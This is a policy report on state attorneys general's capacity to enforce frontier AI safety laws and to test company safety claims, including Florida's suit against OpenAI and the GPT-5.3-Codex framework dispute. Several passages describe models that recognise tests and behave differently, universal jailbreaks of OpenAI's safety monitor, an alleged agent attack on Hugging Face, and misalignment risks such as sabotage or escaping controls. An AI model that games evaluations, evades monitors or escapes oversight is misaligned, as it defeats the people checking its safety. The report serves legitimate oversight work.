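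Hochul partly agreed with the critics. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended Act shares SB 53's numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk and requires a company to follow its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer writes the details. The attorney general therefore has less room to invent a standard than under the 2025 bill.

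Some of the discretion has moved to DIGIT, which can adopt rules "as needed". But it must give public notice of proposed rules and take comments, and from 2028 it must report annually to the governor and the legislature, including any changes to the Act it recommends. These checks seem adequate for rules about reporting, but they may not satisfy critics if the office gains power over how companies develop their models.

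The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026, would let DIGIT limit the computing resources that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. These decisions are much larger than deciding whether a report arrived on time, and an office that made them without strong technical staff could do serious damage by restricting too much or too little.

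The bill is meant to supply some of the missing expertise by having state-licensed independent examiners evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies cannot "run circles around them". He cited the Hugging Face incident, in which outside investigators had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. If the bill passes, the attorney general could start some investigations from an examiner's findings.

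### Texas

Texas built its technology enforcement around privacy. In June 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a team within the office's Consumer Protection Division to enforce the state's privacy laws. Paxton said it was "poised to become the largest in the country" of its kind. The announcement gave no number of lawyers or technologists, and there appears to be no later public count, so it is impossible to check whether the team became the largest.

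The team enforces laws on data privacy, biometric identifiers such as face scans, data brokers and deceptive trade practices. The deceptive trade practices law is the most useful of these for safety claims. Within months, the office used it to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, over claims about its product's accuracy.

Texas has also shown that it can pursue a long case against a large technology company through to a settlement. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in 2024 over its use of facial recognition, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025 over several privacy claims. These results are weak evidence of the new team's size or skill, because Texas had filed the lawsuits in 2022 and hired private law firms for the Meta case.

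The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to AI systems in general and does not require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents. For private companies, it mainly forbids developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves or commit crimes, discriminating unlawfully, or producing child sexual abuse material.

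The law requires the state to prove intent, so it is poorly suited to most frontier safety problems. A company that releases a model after careless testing probably did not intend to encourage a crime. The office would usually have a better case under the state's deceptive trade practices law if the company had misled the public about the testing.

Only the attorney general can sue under the AI law. The office must run an online form for complaints, and when it receives one, it can issue a civil investigative demand. The law lists what it can request:

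- the system's purpose, intended use and deployment
- the types of data used to train it and the categories of data it processes
- its outputs
- the metrics that the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users
- other relevant documents that the investigation reasonably needs

This list gives a lawyer without a technical background a sensible place to start. But several of the items are only "high-level" descriptions, and someone still has to notice if the company's metrics don't support its claims about its product. Neither the list nor California's subpoena power includes running new tests on the model.

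Before suing, the office must send the company a written notice of the violation and wait 60 days. It cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time, confirms this in writing with supporting documents, and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have fixed but did not, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not be fixed, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

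The waiting period can save a small office money, since many cases will end without a lawsuit. Checking the company's fix may still take technical skill. A lawyer can see that a company has rewritten its usage policy, but someone has to test a chatbot to confirm that it has stopped encouraging self-harm.

The law also gives a developer a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Another defense covers companies that find a violation through internal review and substantially follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. To defeat these defenses, Texas would need someone who can judge whether a company seriously tested its system or followed the framework in practice.

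Paxton ran for the US Senate in 2026 instead of seeking another term, so a new attorney general takes office in January 2027. House Bill 149 will stay in force, but the privacy team was Paxton's initiative. The next attorney general can expand it, merge it with another unit or move its lawyers to other work.

### Virginia's study of its own readiness

Few states have examined their attorney general's technical capacity as closely as Virginia. JCOTS's *Government Organizational Structure* (2025), a study by the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counted about 585 full-time staff in the office, in 27 legal sections. None of the sections works only on technology enforcement, and three come close to the subject:

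| Section or unit | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Crimes | 3 attorneys, 3 other staff | Criminal cases, including new technological threats |
| Technology and Procurement | 6 attorneys | Advice to state agencies that buy technology |
| Consumer Privacy | 2 attorneys, 2 other staff | Privacy and consumer cases, including those against large technology companies |

More lawyers therefore advised the state on technology purchases than investigated technology companies. A case against a frontier developer would most likely go to the two privacy attorneys, who already enforced the state's consumer data law, its genetic privacy law and the federal law on children's online privacy.

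The Virginia office told the commission that technology was not among its top priorities, which were violent crime, opioids and protecting older people. It named several obstacles that more staff would not remove. Courts often dismiss its cases early under Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Technology companies' terms of service often require disputes to go to courts elsewhere, such as California. Virginia's consumer data law gives companies 30 days to fix a violation, and if they do, the office cannot sue. The office said this limits its ability to disclose outcomes publicly.

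The study also found that attorneys with technical experience were "limited", although investigations increasingly require both legal and technical knowledge. It nonetheless described the office as "well positioned to become a leader" if it modernized. That seems optimistic for an office with two privacy attorneys, unless the legislature pays for more.

The commission recommended an 11-person technology unit for cybersecurity, privacy, AI, algorithmic pricing and other new technologies. It would have five attorneys, two investigators, a paralegal, a legal secretary, a dispute resolution specialist and one technologist. The study put the cost at $1,247,479 a year, a little over half of California's request for eight SB 53 positions. Virginia's cost per position is about $113,000, less than half of California's even when California's consultants are excluded. Virginia's figure covers only pay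 and benefits, however, so the real difference is smaller.

In Virginia, the proposed salary for the technologist was $110,000, close to what New York offered its data scientists. That one technologist would have to cover everything from data breaches to machine learning for five attorneys. The attorney general's office supported expanding its workforce, but it is unclear whether the state has funded the unit.

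The commission took Colorado as its model. Colorado's attorney general has about 750 employees, 120 of them in consumer protection. In January 2025 the office set up a Technology and Privacy Protection Unit with three attorneys, a cybersecurity fellow and a position for a technologist. The unit grew out of the work of two attorneys whom the state funded in 2022 to write privacy rules. They moved to enforcement when the rules were finished.

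The Colorado unit writes rules, reviews bills and enforces laws on privacy, data breaches and AI. It leads some cases but mainly advises the rest of the consumer protection staff. Its lead attorney manages the unit while handling one or two cases. In July 2025, six months after the unit began, it was still recruiting the technologist. The job included helping to draft investigative demands, analyzing the evidence and explaining it to lawyers. According to the job advertisement, nobody would be an expert in all the listed subjects, which ranged from online advertising to algorithm design.

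Experts are also scarce elsewhere in state government, so small offices may have difficulty borrowing them. StateScoop cites a November 2026 survey by an association of state chief information officers, in which 75 percent of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge for overseeing AI. More than half had no dedicated AI budget.

States could also share information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to send confidential AI safety reports to other states. A state without a reporting law could then learn about an incident from New York. Its attorney general would still need someone who could understand the report and decide whether the company had broken that state's law.

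### Delaware

Delaware has about a million residents, but roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, as are OpenAI's main business and Anthropic. Its attorney general's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, has a staff in the hundreds. Delaware has no county district attorneys, so that staff also prosecutes nearly all of the state's crimes, which leaves far fewer people for consumer, charity and technology cases.

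Incorporation gives Delaware only limited control over a company. The state's law governs a corporation's internal affairs, such as the duties of its directors, but shareholders usually bring the lawsuits over those duties. The attorney general can ask the state's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but that remedy is too extreme to be a practical response to a weak safety test.

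Delaware's attorney general has more authority when a charity is involved, which is why the state reviewed OpenAI's restructuring alongside California. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so Delaware's influence over frontier AI comes largely from supervising OpenAI, and its small office must find the lawyers and the financial and technical advice to do that.

The Virginia study cites Colorado's attorney general as saying that Delaware, Oregon and Massachusetts have each hired a technologist for their consumer protection or privacy units.

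### Comparing the offices

The table compares the units most likely to handle a frontier AI case. The legal column draws on a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Regulating the Frontier* identifies California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. "Unknown" means there appears to be no public figure.

| Office and unit | Lawyers | Technologists | Annual budget | AI statute |
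|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 team (requested) | Unknown share of 8 positions | Unknown | $2.204 million requested for 2026-27 | SB 53 |
| New York: ASSET Unit | Unknown; hiring in November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York: Bureau of Internet and Technology | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | RAISE Act, with ASSET in the lead |
| New York: Research and Analytics Department | Unknown | Team of 10, including data scientists and analysts (2023) | Unknown | Supports the whole office |
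| Texas: privacy and technology team | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | House Bill 149, not specific to frontier AI |
| Colorado: Technology and Privacy Protection Unit | 3 | 1 position, vacant in July 2025 | Unknown | Colorado AI Act, not specific to frontier AI; legislators postponed its start |
| Virginia: Consumer Privacy Unit | 2 | None listed | Unknown | No frontier AI law |
| Virginia: technology unit (proposed) | 5 | 1 | $1.25 million | No frontier AI law |
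| Delaware: consumer protection and privacy staff | Unknown | At least 1 | Unknown | No frontier AI law |

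## Testing whether a company's safety claim is true

Whether an attorney general's office can test a safety claim depends mostly on what the claim is about. Lawyers can often check a claim about what the company did by reading its records. The office needs data staff to check a published error rate, and specialist testers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the claim is a forecast, nobody can test it until the period it covers arrives.

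### The procedure

Testing a claim takes five steps:

1. Fix the exact words.
2. Decide what would make them false.
3. Get the evidence.
4. Judge the evidence.
5. Show that the claim mattered to the public.

The office needs the claim's wording, its date, the product version and the intended audience. Web pages change, so investigators should save copies early. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers, quotes the text of a ChatGPT setting that was supposed to make the product "more helpful as you chat". OpenAI had reworded that text by the time Florida sued.

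Investigators should decide what would make the claim false before they look at the evidence. If a company says its model "always" refuses to help with weapons, one harmful answer disproves the claim. If the company says "usually", investigators need to set a minimum refusal rate first, or each side will choose one that suits the results.

The evidence can come from subpoenas, employees, published research or the product itself. The office then has to judge whether the claim was more likely than not false or misleading. This takes legal judgment as well as technical skill, because an accurate number can still mislead if the company doesn't explain what it means.

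Florida's consumer protection law covers statements "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The Florida Attorney General argues that safety affects whether people choose to use ChatGPT. That argument is easier to make about an advertisement that promises to keep teenagers safe than about a figure deep in a technical report.

### Four kinds of claim

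The table sorts safety claims by the skill needed to test them. The examples are simplified.

| What the claim is about | Example | What the office needs | Can it manage alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | "We tested this model for three months" | Records and witnesses | Usually |
| What the company measured | "Our error rate is below 1 in 100,000" | Test data and someone who can read it | Only with data staff |
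| How capable or safe the model is | "This model cannot help anyone build a weapon" | New tests of the model | Only for simple tests of a public product |
| What will happen | "We will be able to control future models" | Evidence that does not exist yet | No |

One allegation may raise both factual and technical questions. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how well it tests ChatGPT. It alleges that the company evaluated GPT-4o for a week instead of months so that it could launch a day before a Google release. A lawyer could use test logs, calendars and emails to establish how long the tests took, but someone who knows how to test models would have to judge whether a week was enough.

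A data analyst can check a measurement by recalculating the published figure, seeing which cases the company left out and comparing the scoring rules with the wording of the claim. New York's data team could probably do this. It is harder to tell whether the test measured the right thing. A model might score badly on a biology exam and still give useful help with one dangerous step, and an analyst without training in biology could easily miss that.

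Some tests of the model itself are simple. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about risky behavior. According to the Florida complaint, ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. An investigator could run the same test with an ordinary account, but the office would need to keep full transcripts and record the model version.

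Florida's complaint describes no tests by the office's own staff and relies instead on published studies, journalists' experiments and conversations quoted in other lawsuits. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One study, for example, found errors in about 45 percent of answers about the news, but it covered several AI assistants, so that figure is not ChatGPT's own error rate. The evidence also spans several versions of ChatGPT, and a test of an old model is little help in judging whether a later safety claim was true.

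Tests for dangerous capabilities are much harder. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers need biology expertise, secure facilities and often a version of the model without its usual refusals. Since California's subpoena power does not expressly include access to a working model, the attorney general's office would probably have to rely on the company's own tests or persuade the company to give outside experts access.

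Forecasts are the hardest claims to prove false. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a four-year goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but warned that the company was "not guaranteed to succeed". Experts disagreed about whether it would, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them. An attorney general's office could still investigate whether a company believed its forecast or hid facts that made it unreasonable.

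### Texas and Pieces Technologies

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, in a case about a measurement. Pieces sold software that used AI to summarize hospital patients' conditions and treatment. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time.

Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). Hallucinations are false or misleading statements that an AI system produces. Troutman (2024), a law firm, reports the same figures.

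The two limits are the same, because 0.001 percent is 1 in 100,000. A hospital could not tell from the numbers how a critical error differed from a severe one. It would also need to know who decided which errors were severe, and whether the rate counted errors that staff corrected before anyone used the summary.

Texas concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The company stressed that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state about its future conduct, and not a financial settlement (Healthcare Dive).

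The agreement gave Pieces a choice between clearly disclosing what its metrics meant and having an outside auditor substantiate them, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement would last five years, although the state could end it after one year if the company asked.

These terms suit an office with few technical staff because the company has to explain its numbers or find someone to check them. The terms do not establish the true error rate. There appears to be no public account of how many summaries Texas checked, if any, or how it decided the figures were likely inaccurate.

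### How many summaries would someone have to check?

Supporting Pieces' claim at 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error.

Suppose the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000. The chance that one randomly chosen summary has no severe error would be 0.99999, and the chance that *n* summaries all have none would be 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The sample has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

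0.99999^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,572

If checkers found no severe errors in a sample of about 300,000 summaries, they could reasonably reject a true rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher, because such a rate would produce no severe errors at most 5 percent of the time. A common shortcut for estimating this sample size, the "rule of three", is to divide three by the rate. If the checkers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and with two errors they would need about 630,000.

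Pieces had enough summaries to test its claim, but checking them would take a long time. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million, which could include as many as 54 severe errors even if the advertised rate was right. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. That is at least 50 times the expert hours that California's requested SB 53 consulting budget would buy.

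An AI system could screen the summaries today and leave the doubtful ones to clinicians. Someone would first have to measure the share of severe errors the system misses, because the office would need that rate to set the sample size. If the system missed one in five, the required sample would rise from 300,000 to about 375,000.

Ninety-five percent confidence is a scientific convention that courts do not require in civil cases. But even 50 percent confidence would take about 69,000 error-free summaries. The sample must also be random and come from the advertised version of the software. Error-free results at one hospital may not apply to another with sicker patients or messier notes.

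In a lawsuit, however, Texas would only have had to show that Pieces' claim was false or misleading, and exposing a large exaggeration is much easier than confirming that a rate is correct. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would have about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one severe error. If Pieces' claim were true, the chance would be only about 3 percent. Finding even one severe error would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, and a small team could check 3,000 summaries in a few weeks.

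Small exaggerations are harder to catch. The office would need to check roughly 900,000 summaries to have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 2 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000. The office would do better to ask Pieces how many summaries the company had checked. If Pieces had checked 5,000, it could not have known that its rate was below 1 in 100,000, however carefully it had read them.

No attorney general's office appears to have published a test of an AI accuracy claim on this scale since the settlement. Ordinary chatbot behavior can often be tested with a smaller sample, because the failure rates at issue are often higher. If an office held 300 test conversations and none of them went wrong, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in such conversations was below 1 percent.

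### Florida and OpenAI's computing promise

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists four claims of unfair and deceptive trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. Most of the case concerns harm to ChatGPT users, especially children. California sued later in the year.

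Florida alleges that Altman promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to Superalignment, a team working on the control of advanced AI, but that OpenAI provided only 1 to 2 percent, much of it on its oldest and worst chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

To check whether OpenAI gave the team the computing power it promised, an attorney general's office needs to know what the company promised, how much computing power it had and how much the team received. The office doesn't need to test a model.

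Florida's complaint says that in 2022 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power. But OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023, and the wording was "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise therefore covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which could be a much smaller share of everything it used later.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date. It would have to give the effort 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company used 300 units in a later year, five units would be less than 2 percent of that year's total. Florida's figure could then be correct even if OpenAI kept its promise.

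The promise also did not specify the timing. A source familiar with the team said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, and described three possible readings (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table applies these readings to the ten months before OpenAI disbanded the team, assuming that Florida's figure of 1 to 2 percent is a share of the July 2023 total.

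| Reading of the promise | Share due after ten months | Would 1 to 2 percent break it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of the four years | About 17 percent | Yes, clearly |
| 5 percent a year for four years | About 4 percent | Yes, by less |
| 1 or 2 percent a year at first, and most of the rest in the fourth year | About 1 to 2 percent | No |

On the last reading, most of the computing power would not be due until the year ending in July 2027. OpenAI could also argue that work outside the Superalignment team counts toward the total, because it promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute.

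Still, the evidence so far suggests that the team got much less than it expected. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the July 2023 total, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Florida's figure of 1 to 2 percent comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

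Company records could settle most of this. Kahn's account suggests what to ask for:

- contracts and inventories that show how much computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023
- the quarterly budgets that divided it among teams
- the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets, and the replies
- usage logs that show which chips the team used and for how long
- messages about what the 20 percent meant, especially from before the announcement

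The people who took part in the decisions could explain the gaps. One is Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, who told the team it would not get the extra capacity. An accountant could add up the budgets, but someone with technical knowledge would have to convert old and new chips into a common unit. Most attorney general offices could do this with little outside help.

Florida had apparently not obtained internal documents from OpenAI when it sued. The footnotes in its complaint cite news reports, studies, other court cases and OpenAI's public statements, but no internal documents that the state itself had obtained. Florida can ask for them as the lawsuit proceeds. It also has help from Keller Postman, a private law firm that supplied three of the lawyers named on the complaint.

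Proving that OpenAI fell short of its promise would not be enough to win the case. A company can sincerely make a promise and later break it, so Florida might also have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep this one, or kept repeating it despite knowing it would be broken. The state would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. OpenAI made it in an announcement inviting machine learning researchers to apply for jobs, and probably few ChatGPT users chose the product because of it.

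This may be why Florida does not list the computing promise among the statements it calls deceptive. The list includes broader claims about OpenAI's commitment to safety and its testing of ChatGPT. The allegation about computing power supports Florida's argument that those claims were deceptive, because it suggests that OpenAI devoted less to safety than its public statements implied. Florida could therefore lose this point and still win the case.

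OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the allegation about computing power. It did not respond to Kahn in 2024. After Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained about "struggling for compute", Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and promised to keep improving the company's safety work. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not immediately respond to Florida's lawsuit either. It has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases over similar harms.

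The parties spent part of the lawsuit's first months disputing which court should hear it. A federal judge returned it to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary order against OpenAI. The order would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). There appears to be no public ruling on the request.

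Florida took on a much harder technical job with this request than proving how OpenAI divided its computing power, which budgets can show. A judge deciding whether new models are too dangerous to build without outside controls would need evidence about what those models can do and which guardrails would work.

### Vague claims and company-chosen tests

Many safety claims are too vague to test. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Neither includes a number or a standard, and a company can defend such statements as opinion or ordinary sales talk. The office can best test them by looking for specific facts that they imply. If a company says that it puts safety first, for example, the office can check whether managers overruled the safety staff before a launch and, if so, what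 reasons they wrote down.

Specific claims have a different weakness, which is that the company usually chooses the test. Pieces, for example, developed its own metrics. OpenAI claimed that its ChatGPT agent outperformed humans by a significant margin on "realistic data science tasks". To check that claim, an investigator would need to know who chose the tasks, who the humans were and how much time they had.

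A company can also run many tests and publish only the best results, which can mislead people even if the published results are accurate. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has about a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

A subpoena should cover every relevant test, including those the company abandoned or never published, and any records of when the company set the passing score. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety if the company set the score after seeing the results. An office can establish the timing from dated documents, but it needs technical advice to judge whether a missing test was important.

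### Models that behave differently when tested

Even a thorough and honest test can give the wrong answer if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. AI companies have reported that some of their models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that these models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

Safety tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as obviously invented names, unusually tidy documents, or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. Training data can include descriptions of earlier safety tests, so a model may answer similar prompts more cautiously even if nobody at the company intends it.

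A measured rate can be badly wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks. It recognizes 90 percent of test tasks as tests and never takes the harmful action in those. In the remaining 10 percent it behaves as usual, so the company measures a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests would make the company more confident in the wrong number. The calculation for Pieces has the same limit, because it assumes that the summaries in the sample are like the ones hospitals use.

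An attorney general's office could not easily measure this effect itself. It could ask for the company's records, including:

- transcripts in which the model's reasoning mentions a test
- separate results for tests with and without such signs
- results from tests based on real users' tasks
- incidents and monitoring data from after the release

Interpreting test results takes technical skill. A model may have detected clues that it was being tested even if its written reasoning never mentions a test, because that reasoning does not always show everything that affects its answer. Data from real use is better evidence, but it becomes available only after release and may miss rare events.

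The legal question may be easier than the scientific one. If a company knew that its model often recognized safety tests, and advertised the results without disclosing this, the state could argue that the claim was misleading even though every number was accurate. The office would have to show what the company knew and when, and could look for evidence in emails and draft reports.

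## Checking a model release against the company's own safety framework

Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, an attorney general's office can win a case without proving that a model is dangerous. Lawyers can do much of the work by comparing the framework with company records. They need technical help when the framework leaves something to judgment, such as whether a model crossed a capability threshold or whether a safeguard was sufficient.

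### What the comparison spares the office

The company has already chosen its limits and tests, so the office does not have to decide how much risk is acceptable or design a test for hacking or bioweapons. Often it does not need access to the model either.

But a company could follow a loose framework and still release a dangerous model, or break a strict one by releasing a harmless model.

Some commitments are much easier to check than others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, requires staff to compile test results in a Capabilities Report before a release. A lawyer can find out whether that report exists and when staff finished it. The policy defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches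 High. To dispute whether the safeguards meet that standard, an attorney general's office would need a specialist, and the company could call its own specialist to disagree.

### A release, step by step

The table follows a release in order. The document names are OpenAI's, but other developers keep similar records.

| Step | Main document | Skill needed | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in force | Dated copy of the framework and its change log | Legal | Which document or version applied |
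| Test results | Capabilities Report and test logs | Data analysis and model testing | Whether the tests brought out the model's full ability |
| Threshold decision | Safety advisers' recommendation and management's decision | Legal for the process, a subject expert for the merits | How much discretion the company had |
| Safeguards | Safeguards Report | Security testing | How good is good enough |
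| Published report | System card and the unredacted internal reports | Legal, with technical advice | Whether an omission was misleading |
| Later incidents | Incident reports and monitoring logs | Security investigation | Whether the incident shows that an earlier decision broke the framework |

The office should start with the version of the framework that applied on the day of the release. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change, so the copy on its website on release day may already have been out of date. Internal approval records would show when the change took effect.

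OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three tests of the model's hacking ability. One of them, Cyber Range, simulates attacks on a computer network. The model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as a pass if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. This is a cautious way to measure a dangerous ability, because a model that succeeds in only 10 percent of attempts at a scenario still has about an 81 percent chance of passing it.

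A data analyst could recalculate figures like these. OpenAI reported a Cyber Range pass rate of 47 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, but it appears to have counted four scenarios without a recorded result as failures. Leaving them out raises the rate to 64 percent. Counting them as failures makes GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement look larger, but it doesn't affect whether that model crossed a threshold.

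It is harder to tell whether the testers brought out everything the model could do. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to testing with the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. An engineer could check the logs to see whether the tests used both.

**Threshold decision.** At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee makes the final one. OpenAI calls its threshold decisions a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

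OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it had passed the thresholds on all three tests, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model was that capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more strongly in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework". An attorney general could therefore rely on the company's own classification and go straight to checking the safeguards.

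If OpenAI had rated the model below High, the office would have needed a security expert to argue that no reasonable reading of the results supported that decision. Lawyers could still check whether OpenAI followed its own process. The Preparedness Framework requires staff to set in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold, so changing those scores later could itself violate the framework.

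OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get around a safeguard. They tested one part of the safeguards, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers, with earlier models. They found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the overall risk sufficiently low because it expected new jailbreaks to be hard to find and its other monitoring to catch people who used them.

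Experts could argue at length about whether that was reasonable, but the office can check something simpler. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and sets a minimum level of effectiveness. Investigators could ask what the minimum was, when staff set it, and whether the safeguard reached it.

The system card contains a public summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI left out some material, including details that might help attackers. A lawyer with both documents could spot a missing result, but might need an engineer to explain whether including it would have changed a reader's view of the risk.

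An incident after a release, or during the testing of an unreleased model, can cast doubt on an earlier decision. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved appeared to have met the Critical level for cybersecurity. Security investigators would have to use the logs to work out what the model did without human help. Even if Calvin is right, the incident alone would not prove that OpenAI had broken its framework earlier, because OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The attorney general's office would have to show what the company knew, or should have known under its own procedures, when it made the decision.

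### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or escaping the company's controls.

The Preparedness Framework lists four measures for models that are High in cybersecurity:

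- security controls that meet the High standard
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment
- contributions to cyberdefense policies and tools

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability but did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if such a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws.

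OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and might suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It promised to clarify the framework's intended meaning in future versions. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model.

The Preparedness Framework's wording supports the Midas Project's position. OpenAI's condition, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, appears in a column that describes the risks of High cyber capability. The next column lists the safeguards and does not mention autonomy. Calvin said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published before the dispute, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against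 misalignment.

OpenAI's reading still has some support. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in the row for High cyber capability depends on long-range autonomy. Another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models that reach High. No court appears to have decided how to read an SB 53 framework. Because a framework is not a contract, courts may not interpret its ambiguities against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts.

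If the Midas Project is right about the wording, the system card already contains much of the state's evidence. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, but only asynchronously, so it did not review actions in time to stop them. The company acknowledged that this was not enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

OpenAI could also argue in its defense that the model lacked autonomy, which the framework's appendix lists as one way to show that the misalignment risk is low. But OpenAI would probably have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report before using the model widely inside the company, and a lawyer could check whether it did.

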